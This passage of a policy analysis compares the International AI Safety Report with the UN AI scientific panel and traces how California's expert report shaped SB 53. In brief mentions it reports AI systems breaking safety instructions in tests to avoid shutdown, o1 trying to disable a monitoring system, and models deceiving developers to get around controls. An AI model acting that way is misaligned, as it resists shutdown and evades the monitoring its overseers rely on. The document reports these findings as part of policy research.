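The other drawback is breadth. With so many members to satisfy, the panel covers topics ranging from agriculture to child safety, and it had less than five months to write about them. Bengio's other team spent February to July 2025 on planning alone for the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which covers eight groups of risks. Governments' requests in February 2026 would widen the UN panel's work further. The Group of 77's requests included affordable finance and technology transfer, which are reasonable demands that a synthesis of research cannot settle.

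The Global Network Initiative argues in its assessment that the Dialogue's ambition limits it, and that neither the Dialogue nor the panel's report engages directly with the economic and geopolitical structures behind many of AI's problems. Bengio did name the interests involved in his remarks, but that is easier for a co-chair speaking at a launch than for 40 experts writing a document meant for every government.

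The panel can avoid the problem of breadth by publishing short briefs on single subjects, as it did in September. It doesn't have to wait for the next Dialogue to publish them.

UN backing slows a report less than it seems to. Nearly three years passed between the advisory body's first meeting and the panel's first report, and by then the International AI Safety Report was in its second full edition. But most of that time passed before the panel had a mandate. Once it had one, the UN took ten months to recruit 40 people and publish, only a few months longer than the British route had taken.

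### Do the two reports compete?

In principle they divide the work, much as the Carnegie and Oxford Martin researchers proposed. The UN also nominates an adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

The UN panel also assesses AI's capabilities, security and risk management, though, which are the main subjects of the International AI Safety Report. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, and in July the UN panel's report found that safeguards were not keeping up. These findings would support each other more if the two groups were unconnected, but Bengio leads both, so a sceptical official can fairly count them as less than two independent opinions.

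The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report do compete for space in official texts. In Paris, governments endorsed the panel but not the report, which some of them may have regarded as older and less inclusive. They may also simply have preferred a panel that did not exist yet and so had not published any findings they disliked. The New Delhi declaration mentioned neither, so it does not help decide between these explanations.

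The arrangement works best if the two reports have different readers. Staff at a national AI institute who are deciding how to test a model need the depth of the International AI Safety Report, and it matters little to them that only 29 countries nominated advisers. A foreign ministry preparing for the Global Dialogue needs a document that other delegations will accept as common ground, and they are more likely to accept the UN panel's report. But the International AI Safety Report has the fullest account of the frontier risks, while the UN panel's report has the formal place at the Global Dialogue. Most governments will therefore encounter those risks as one subject among seven, and the risks were not among the points everyone could agree on in Geneva in July.

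## Who writes the reports, and how do they agree?

Governments nominated advisers for the International AI Safety Report and voted on who would write the UN panel's report, but the scientists decide what goes in, and governments do not approve either text line by line. So it matters who those scientists are, how they settle disagreements, and whether officials who have never heard of them have reason to trust the result. Both groups aim for broad agreement and do not recommend policies, which helps keep more governments' support but gives legislators very little to copy.

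### How the International AI Safety Report comes together

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published three months before the interim edition, sets out the basic rules. The rules give most of the power to the chair, Bengio. He appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say over the scope and content, including the wording. He also chairs the meetings of the Expert Advisory Panel, which is supposed to meet at least twice during each report to comment on drafts.

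Officials wrote these rules for the first two publications only, but their main features remain. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio, the lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and several chapter leads. They list 30 civil society groups and 18 companies among the reviewers, and count NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, as a civil society group.

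The writers have full discretion over the content. Bengio wrote in his foreword to the 2025 edition that it was important to him that the British government had agreed to their complete independence. His team publishes the reviewers' names, while the climate panel also publishes every comment with the authors' reply. That practice is worth copying, because some of the AI report's reviewers sell the products it assesses.

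### What happens when the experts disagree

For the International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio and the secretariat first try to get the Expert Advisory Panel to agree. If the panel can't agree, Bengio decides. Panel members then see a nearly final version, and UK government rules let anyone who still objects say so in a footnote or an appendix. A country's nominee therefore cannot remove a sentence, whereas delegates to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change can get a finding deleted if they object strongly enough.

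Under the rules, the writers are also supposed to state clearly where experts agree and, where they don't, to explain why and present the debate objectively. In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues apply this to how capable AI will become by 2030 and call three outcomes plausible. Progress could slow or stop, for example because data or energy runs short; it could continue at its current rate; or it could speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

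The International AI Safety Report 2025 found broad agreement that the AI of the time was not capable enough to escape human control. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, others thought it was likely, and a third group thought it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

This is honest, and it gives extreme possibilities more room than critics say the climate panel does. But the three scenarios for 2030 cover almost everything that could happen, so ministers can cite the same page to justify waiting, by pointing to the plateau, or acting, by pointing to the acceleration.

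### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly set more specific rules for who could sit on the UN panel than for how its members should work. Members serve as individuals, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated and while serving. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines, as co-chairs on 3 March 2026.

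The UN General Assembly set no rule for how its AI panel should settle disagreements, neither a voting threshold nor a requirement of consensus. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The panel's members had to write their own rules of procedure, whereas in the climate panel and its biodiversity equivalent, all the member governments meet to decide them.

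The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records Bengio telling the General Assembly on 19 June how the panel wrote its report. Members ranked seven working groups, one for each domain, by where they could contribute most. Every member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, which grew out of a retreat in Madrid in April, dealt with urgent questions about the text, and the whole panel met weekly. Ressa later said that the panel had written the report in about a month and a half.

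The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a "broad consensus" among the panel's members, who did not have to endorse every point. This formula comes almost word for word from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose members were agreeing on recommendations rather than evidence.

Ressa told the Assembly that any member could challenge the wording or register that they could not support it, and that such dissent "stays visible". Readers can see some of it in a passage on elections, where the panel reports that some experts attribute recent cases to interference using AI while others contest this. But the panel does not say how many members took each view, or why.

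In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden criticize the panel for playing down disagreements among its members. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it treats minority views. Their criticism carries some weight because Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

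Ressa herself acknowledged to the Assembly that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and said governments should therefore treat the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Critics of the climate panel had to infer this caution from decades of predictions. But a sceptic could conclude from her remark that a co-chair was more worried than the evidence her colleagues accepted would justify.

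The UN text also seems to have had less outside checking than the International AI Safety Report. The panel may consult other experts informally, and Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might set up a mechanism for this, but it had little time to do so before the July launch.

Disclosure is another weak point. Britain's delegate had said that governments would need to trust the panel's independence if they were to use its reports, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Members must declare their interests to the UN, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations published. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database. The climate panel keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The AI panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain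 and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues add that none of this is evidence of capture.

### Who has the last word?

The panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed instead that an Advisory Council could amend the wording by a two-thirds majority and would then approve the whole report, unanimously if possible and by two-thirds if not. This would have given governments some ownership of the findings without letting a few of them block a sentence, as they can in the climate panel, but it would also have let a two-thirds majority change the scientific findings.

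The UN General Assembly kept the power to decide, during the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The panel will therefore publish its first full annual report only a few months before the governments that receive it can reconsider its future. This puts less pressure on members than line-by-line approval would, but they will be aware of it.

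| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Final say on wording | The chair | The 40 members together |
| Unresolved disagreement | Chair decides; advisers may add a footnote or appendix | No published rule; members can register an objection |
| Outside review | Specialists, companies and civil society groups | Informal consultation allowed |
| Interests | Principles call for transparency about contributors' interests | Members must disclose; no individual declarations in public |
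| Governments approve the text | No | No |
| Policy recommendations | No | No |

### Why neither report recommends policies

The British rules require the International AI Safety Report to be neutral on policy, and the General Assembly asked the UN panel for summaries that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". At the panel's launch on 1 July 2026, according to the UN transcript of the press conference, Bengio said that making recommendations would leave the work "very politicized" and that mixing preferences with truth distorts the truth. People who had watched governments argue over the climate panel's summaries had advised the UN panel to keep the two separate. Ressa gave the more practical reason that scientists who do not prescribe anything can write a report that is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

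A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Another, from the news agency AFP, said that the climate panel had spent its early years explaining the science, "and it didn't work". Bengio replied that the UN had given the Global Dialogue the job of finding agreement on policy, and that he and Ressa were active in policy debates outside the panel.

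That division of labour is sensible in principle, but it depends on the Dialogue doing its part. The co-chairs of the Geneva meeting left the panel's warning about safeguards out of their list of agreed points. Guterres partly made up for this at the launch by telling governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026), but he was speaking for himself and did not propose a rule.

Some governments would like the scientists to go further and give advice. At the June briefing, the Philippines asked for specific recommendations for developing countries, and Kenya's delegate looked forward to the panel's "recommendation". Countries with few AI specialists have the most to gain from advice they can use directly, and they are the countries the panel most wants to serve.

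The rule is less strict in practice than the co-chairs made it sound, because the panel did make some mild policy judgements. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" and argued that banning minors from all generative AI would cut them off from useful applications and leave adults unprotected. It also suggested that a global fund for AI, which Guterres has proposed, might help poorer countries.

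The panel does not provide anything a legislator could paste into a bill. A law has to define which companies it covers, what they must do and by when, and the penalty if they don't. A report without recommendations can describe safety testing at length without settling any of these points. California's expert group, which did offer principles, was writing for one state's lawmakers and did not need a report that China and Saudi Arabia would accept.

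Neutrality keeps more governments involved, but not all of them. The United States declined to back one report and voted against the panel behind the other, though neither group had told it to do anything. Neutrality also lets supportive governments avoid taking a position on policy. DSIT, Britain's technology department, praised the 2025 edition as an evidence base in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, without having to accept or reject any proposals.

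United Nations University (2025) advised scientific panels to avoid prescribing policy while making their findings directly applicable to decisions. A panel can do both by comparing policy options without recommending one. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, found limited evidence on whether they work, and plans a brief on their effectiveness. If the panel can show, for example, that mandatory incident reporting has caught more problems than voluntary codes, legislators will have little need for a recommendation.

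The International AI Safety Report can also influence policy through its Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are supposed to share and promote Bengio's findings in their own countries. Some members are officials, and their influence may never show up as a citation.

### Bengio's two chairs

Bengio's reputation gets a report read. He is one of the most cited computer scientists alive and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the field's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He had also run the International AI Safety Report for more than two years before the UN panel first met, which must have helped with the panel's short deadline. The panel's own members elected him, so Britain did not impose him on the UN.

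Four other members of the UN panel worked on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers. Five of that report's secretariat staff come from Mila, which Bengio founded, and several people from Mila's community contributed to the UN report. *Singapore Consensus 2026* came out of a scientific meeting on AI safety in May 2026. Its two lead writers, Casper and Mindermann (2026), had both worked on the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio sat on its steering committee, so it adds less independent support than it seems to.

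Bengio's own views are well known. In 2023, months before Britain made him chair, he signed both the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. He also co-leads LawZero, a non-profit he set up to develop safer kinds of AI. At the July press conference he said it was his role "to raise a warning" that AI might soon accelerate its own development while the world was unprepared. Ressa, making a political point of her own, stressed that she was "speaking not as a panel chair", but few listeners will keep track of when the chairs are speaking for themselves.

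But there is some evidence that the process restrains him. He told the reporters there was no evidence that AI progress had reached a plateau, although he said companies might stall at any time. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, on which he has the final say, treats a slowdown as one of three plausible futures and does not rank them. He has less power on the UN panel, where he is one of 40 members and one of two chairs.

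Tucker and colleagues think the influence shows anyway. They argue that the UN panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and treated existing harms much more thinly, and that this matches the research of its most prominent members. They name nobody and do not question anyone's integrity. Judging by the space each topic gets, the charge looks overstated, since much of the panel's report concerns neglected languages, unequal access, children's rights and disinformation, which is Ressa's own subject. Their objection that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics is stronger, because without an explanation readers have to guess the reasons.

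The bigger risk may be practical, because a government that distrusts Bengio has a reason to dismiss both reports, and both would suffer if he fell ill or lost his reputation. The panel is better protected because it has a second chair and its members can elect a replacement. But the British rules give the chair of the International AI Safety Report so much authority that Bengio's successor would largely determine what kind of document it became.

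### Researchers who reject the framing

LeCun is the best-known dissenter. In June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He has argued that language models, which learn mostly from text, lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. He has also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, so people who expect machines to seize power are projecting human nature onto them.

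The first argument has become harder to defend. The UN panel reports that AI agents outperform human researchers on some engineering tasks that take up to two hours, and that they can complete increasingly long tasks. LeCun could still be right about the physical world, but this progress in digital work means that a model can be dangerous, for example in a cyberattack, without matching humans at everything.

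The second argument does not depend on capability. The relevant evidence is that some AI systems have broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. People who worry about loss of control say a system doesn't need to want power to do this, because almost any goal is easier to pursue while switched on. LeCun would reply that engineers choose the goals and can build in limits. The two sides disagree about whether engineers can do so reliably, and Bengio thinks nobody yet knows how.

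Hinton is a senior adviser to both full editions of the International AI Safety Report. LeCun is not listed as a contributor to either, though Meta reviewed drafts of both. Two other sceptics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, did contribute to both. They argue that AI is a normal technology and doubt many claims about catastrophe.

A different group of critics accepts that AI is dangerous but wants governments to deal with present harms first. When the pause letter came out in March 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that it diverted attention from the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also thought talk of all-powerful machines helped AI companies by making their products sound more impressive than they were.

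The International AI Safety Report has moved away from these critics. Deborah Raji, who audits AI systems for bias, and Emma Strubell, who studies their energy use, helped write the 2025 edition. Neither is listed as a writer of the narrower 2026 edition. This may be because the team needs fewer specialists in subjects it has dropped. But readers who put present harms first will now find more about them in the UN panel's report, and may reasonably suspect that the experts still writing the International AI Safety Report agree partly because it covers less.

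### One sentence and its signatures

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known expert statement on AI risk on 30 May 2023. In 22 words, the signatories stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no evidence or proposal, so it is a fairly good test of how much influence signatures can have without an argument.

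They brought a good deal of attention. Sunak responded that his government was looking at the issue very carefully, and about a week later he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In September the sentence got a more prominent mention than most reports of several hundred pages have had, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament. She also called for a global panel on AI modelled on the climate panel.

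It is much less clear that the statement caused what followed. Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies the week before it came out. The Bletchley signatories recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not use the word "extinction". The statement was easy to sign because it was one short sentence. Its signatories did not have to agree on how extinction might happen, how likely it was or what governments should do about it, all questions that officials had to face when they began drafting.

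Signatures also persuade only those who respect the signatories. Politicians could see that two of the three Turing Award winners had signed, but also that the third, LeCun, thought the idea ridiculous. In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in public in Toronto. Most of the audience sided with Bengio both before and after the debate, but a few per cent moved towards LeCun's side. One debate in front of a paying audience is weak evidence, but it suggests that a list of eminent names can win more support than the arguments behind it.

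### Experiments on expert messages

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every condition, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

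This counts against the fear that talk of extinction distracts ordinary readers from present harms. But critics mainly object to what officials work on, which an experiment with headlines cannot measure. Governments have limited time and staff, so work on extinction risk may leave less for present harms, even if readers can worry about both.

The effect of telling people that experts agree is better understood for climate change than for AI. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested such messages on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change corrected their estimates of the consensus. It slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but not their support for public action. The same approach might achieve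 less for AI risk, because no comparable figure exists. Telling people that experts disagree might even reassure them, which would be a problem for scientists whose rules require them to report disagreement.

For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI policy organisation to email more than 7,300 US state legislators about AI. Some emails relied on expert information and others told a story. Legislators engaged with the stories about as much as with the expert information, as measured by actions such as clicking on a link.

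Clicking on a link is a much smaller step than voting for a bill, and an unsolicited email has far less authority than a report from a panel that the legislator's own government helped to create. Still, the finding is awkward for scientists who expect careful evidence to attract more attention than a good anecdote. The UN panel seems to have understood that anecdotes attract attention. It told the story of a 14-year-old boy whose chatbot companion encouraged him shortly before he killed himself, as his mother had described in testimony to the US Congress.

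## How do reports get into legislation?

Governments at the AI summits asked for expert advice but left most of it out of the texts they signed. California's legislators used more of the advice they received. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislators named an expert report in the law and repeated several of its sentences almost word for word, but left out its call for independent checks on what the companies claim.

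### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 53 replaced a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the older bill, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have required independent audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to keep the rules up to date. If a model killed people or damaged property, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

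The legislature passed SB 1047 with broad support. But several federal politicians from California, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, shared the industry's worry that it would hold back innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he first wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

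### A report for the governor

Newsom asked three people to lead that work: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who runs the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments, and released the final version on 17 June.

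Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote that they were not arguing for or against any particular bill. They offered eight principles instead. The first four are fairly general, such as using many kinds of evidence and building safety in early. The last four give a legislator something to work with:

- Companies should disclose more about their data, safety practices, security and testing.
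- The law should protect whistleblowers and independent testers.
- The government should collect reports of harmful incidents.
- Legislators should choose carefully which developers a law covers, and be able to change the criteria later.

The California group drew directly on the International AI Safety Report, which makes no recommendations itself, for the scientific evidence behind its own recommendations. Four of the California contributors (Rishi Bommasani, Deborah Raji, Percy Liang and Dawn Song) had also worked on the international report's 2025 edition, and Yoshua Bengio reviewed the California draft.

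The group also described what had changed since Newsom's veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one study. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group thought the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown in the three months since its draft.

### From a one-sentence bill to a law

Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025) on 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the working group's draft report came out. As introduced, the bill has a single section, which declares that the legislature intends to pass safeguards for frontier models. These might include the working group's findings but would not be limited to them.

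The Senate passed SB 53 on 28 May, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). This was three weeks before the final report, and the bill was probably much narrower then, because the committee's July analysis still gives its subject as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". CalCompute is a proposed public computing cluster for researchers, and both it and the whistleblower protections came from SB 1047.

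Wiener amended the bill three weeks after the final report, and the version that the committee considered in July also required companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He told the committee that he was drawing on the working group's recommendations. The committee's staff then went through the bill topic by topic, quoting the relevant passages of the report with page numbers. No comparable record exists for any summit declaration. Wiener and the staff made these statements while the bill was still changing.

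The committee strengthened the bill in July, partly by adding more of the report's ideas. In early September Wiener cut it back to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, still states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". But the staff had written in July that the bill incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" from the working group, and now wrote that it incorporated "some" of the recommendations.

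### Which recommendations became law

The table compares the report with the law that Newsom signed on 29 September.

| Working group's recommendation | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and how they reduce risks | Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year | Adopted |
| Disclose how companies protect unreleased models from theft | The framework must cover this | Adopted |
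| Disclose testing before release, including how independent outside testers were | Large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the extent of outside involvement | Weakened |
| Disclose where training data comes from and how people use the models | Only the intended uses | Mostly left out |
| Have third parties assess risks | Companies must describe how they approach this | No duty to do it |
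| Give independent researchers legal protection for testing models | Nothing | Left out |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps even when a company has broken no law | Protects employees who work on safety risks, including when they report serious dangers that are legal | Adopted, without contractors |
| Require incident reports from developers and allow them from users | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; the public may report too | Adopted, with a narrow definition |
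| Avoid thresholds based only on computation or on company size | 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Partly ignored |
| Make thresholds easy to update | A state department advises the legislature every year | Weakened |

Some of the gaps have innocent explanations. For example, California already had a 2024 law on disclosing training data, so there was less reason to include that requirement in SB 53.

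The law's opening findings are the best evidence that its drafters consulted the report. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, provides the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). One finding is that the working group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". Another cites the report and hearing testimony as reflecting advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks. Five more follow the wording of the group's principles too closely to be a coincidence.

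One of these five differs from the working group's text, which named three key instruments for increasing transparency: "Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing". The legislature's version reads "Whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing". The rest of the sentence is the same, so somebody removed third-party evaluations.

### What the legislators removed

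In July the committee had added a duty to hire independent auditors, starting in 2030 to give a young industry time to grow. It supported this with long quotations from the report, which called third-party risk assessment "essential" because developers cannot fully understand their own technology. Wiener's September amendments removed the audits. SB 53 now requires companies to explain what they do about catastrophic risk but does not require anyone outside to check, so it relies much more on trust than on verification, although the report's slogan was "trust but verify."

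The working group had not proposed a date for audits, a list of auditors or a penalty for refusing, so legislators could fairly easily drop the audit requirement without contradicting any particular sentence in the report. The same flexibility helped the bill pass, because general principles are compatible with almost any result of bargaining.

The definition of an incident was narrowed before the bill became law. The July version would have required companies to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. The working group's advice could be used to support either version. It had praised reporting systems in other industries for catching near misses, but it had also advised starting with a narrow definition so that important reports would not get lost among trivial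 ones.

Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described this requirement as a world first. The working group had discussed such behaviour at some length. In one test, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable a monitoring system 5% of the time when it was led to believe that it would be shut down. The law would not have required OpenAI to report that result, because it exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it.

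Wiener's other September cuts included:

- the maximum penalty, which fell from $10 million to $1 million
- the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, which became a yearly set of recommendations from the Department of Technology
- the publication of companies' risk assessments for models they use internally, which became confidential summaries for the state's emergency services office

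Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the law a pared-down successor to SB 1047. This is fair, because nearly all the duties that would have limited what companies build, rather than what they disclose, had been removed before the summer.

### Both sides quoted the report

Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both used the working group's report. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that SB 53 applied the group's "trust but verify" principle through disclosure, without the technical mandates of SB 1047.

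The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, and asked Wiener to align it better with the report. They had a good point about company size. The working group had warned against thresholds based on general company properties, because a small firm can build an influential and risky model, as DeepSeek had shown. SB 53 still reserves its most important duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

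The committee had added the first revenue threshold, of $100 million, in July. Its staff explained this by quoting the report's criticism of thresholds that rely on computation alone, and took the figure from a proposal by Anthropic. But the report also concluded that limits based on company size were generally undesirable for AI, although it accepted them where the aim is to shield start-ups.

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, but he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. The legislature addressed his objection with a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". He probably cared much more about how much the law demanded of companies than about which companies it covered.

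### Why this report succeeded

The California report influenced legislation mainly because Newsom had asked for it. He held the veto and had said publicly what he needed before he would sign a bill. Once the group had given him that analysis, refusing again on the same grounds would have been awkward. The French and Indian governments also supported the International AI Safety Report, but neither had tied a decision to it. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the California report was salient from the day Newsom commissioned it.

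The report also involved people from both sides of the earlier dispute. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 in 2024, while Bengio, who reviewed the draft, had publicly supported it. The sceptic Arvind Narayanan was another reviewer. This made it hard for either camp to dismiss the report as the other side's work. It also helped that Li, a Stanford professor often called the "godmother of AI", has a standing in the technology industry that most safety advocates lack.

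The recommendations also mattered, though they were vague. Wiener could turn "adverse event reporting" into a clause with a deadline and an address for the reports. That would have been harder with a chapter that only described the state of the evidence.

Finally, the bill already existed when the final report came out. Wiener had introduced it five months earlier and the Senate had passed it, so he and his experienced staff could add new material to a text that was halfway through the legislature. If the report had come out in October, after the session ended, that material would have had to wait until the following year. This is the best evidence so far that release dates can matter, if officials have left room in the text for the report's contents.

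### Would the bill have returned anyway?

A sceptic could argue that the report only lent credibility to a law that was coming anyway, and much of the evidence supports this. Wiener promised new legislation before the working group had published anything. CalCompute and the whistleblower protections came from SB 1047, and the working group had treated computing resources for researchers as outside its scope.

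Other states were moving in the same direction. Bommasani and colleagues mention bills in Illinois and New York that would have required companies to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly audits. By July 2025 both houses of New York's legislature had passed theirs, the RAISE Act, which includes a safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protections. New York arrived at that list without a governor's commission. Many of the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, which gave legislators a model to copy.

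The politics had also changed by June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's spending bill. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) presented the report as an answer to the moratorium. Three months later, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) justified the law partly by the federal government's failure to act. If Newsom wanted to stand up to Trump on technology, he had a reason to sign an AI law regardless of what his experts had written.

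So some version of the bill would almost certainly have come back, but it is much less certain that it would have looked like SB 53 or that Newsom would have signed it. The committee staff found that California's bill, unlike New York's, included transparency reports for each new model and an internal channel for employees' concerns, and they traced both to the working group. The copied findings and the July amendments are also evidence of the report's influence.

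The report's effect on Newsom's decision to sign is harder to judge, because his office was directly involved in the bill. At the signing, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". Newsom could have negotiated a lighter bill without the report. Its main contribution may have been to let him sign a bill on the same subject as one he had vetoed a year earlier, without appearing to change his mind. He could say that the evidence had changed, and the working group had written a section documenting how.

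The group's three leaders were more restrained than the politicians, saying the law "moves us towards" their principles. This wording suggests they had noticed that the law left some things out.

### The evidence dilemma reaches Sacramento

The International AI Safety Report also influenced the debate in California, more clearly than it influenced any summit. The easiest idea to trace is the evidence dilemma. Bommasani and colleagues quote the 2025 edition's explanation of it in full, as does the Assembly committee staff's July analysis on its first page. The analysis cites the page in the International AI Safety Report, so the staff had evidently gone back to the original.

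The International AI Safety Report described the "evidence dilemma" without saying whether acting too early or too late was the worse mistake. The committee staff used the passage to argue against waiting. They presented it as a reply to critics who thought the evidence was too weak to justify regulation, and wrote that the report "has warned" of the dilemma. They also wrote that Newsom's veto message had stressed the importance of addressing the evidence dilemma, but his message did not use the phrase, and the edition they quoted came out four months after the veto. The report thus influenced how officials described a decision that the governor had made without using its term.

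The September analysis drops the quotation from the opening summary and includes it only in the background section. By then the debate had moved from whether there was a problem to penalties and definitions.

The UN scientific panel's July 2026 warning about acting too late is broadly consistent with the committee's reading, but Bengio probably brought the idea to the panel himself. The committee's use of the idea is better evidence of influence because its staff had no such connection to the scientists.

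A second trace is in the text of SB 53. None of the summit texts used the International AI Safety Report's risk categories, but one of the law's findings refers to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the report's three categories. The finding gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The California group had used almost the same words when summarising the report, and Wiener quoted them to the committee in July. The legislature never names the report, so a citation count would miss this link.

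The idea of marginal risk entered the bill in a similar way. The working group recommended asking whether a model adds danger beyond what people could already do with older technology, such as a search engine. In September, Wiener exempted risks posed by information already publicly available in much the same form. The exemption narrowed the bill and answered a concern of its opponents.

### Using the law to produce evidence

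The California group also proposed that when the evidence is too weak to justify strict rules, governments start with rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure, incident reporting and access for independent researchers. These rules are relatively cheap for companies, which already have most of the information, so little is lost if the risks turn out to be small. They should also leave legislators better informed when they next consider stricter measures.

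This is a sensible answer and probably the working group's most useful idea. But it assumes that the information will be good enough to learn from and that someone will act on it. SB 53 is weak on the first point, because companies write their own assessments and the definition of an incident leaves out most near misses. From January 2027, the emergency services office will publish a yearly summary of incidents in anonymous, combined form. If the office has received no reports, readers won't be able to tell whether the models were safe, the definition was too narrow, or companies failed to notice or report what happened.

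The group's examples from other industries are only partly encouraging. It noted that even compulsory systems for reporting bad reactions to vaccines have low compliance. It also thought such systems work best for risks that both companies and regulators want to reduce.

### When asking for evidence means delay

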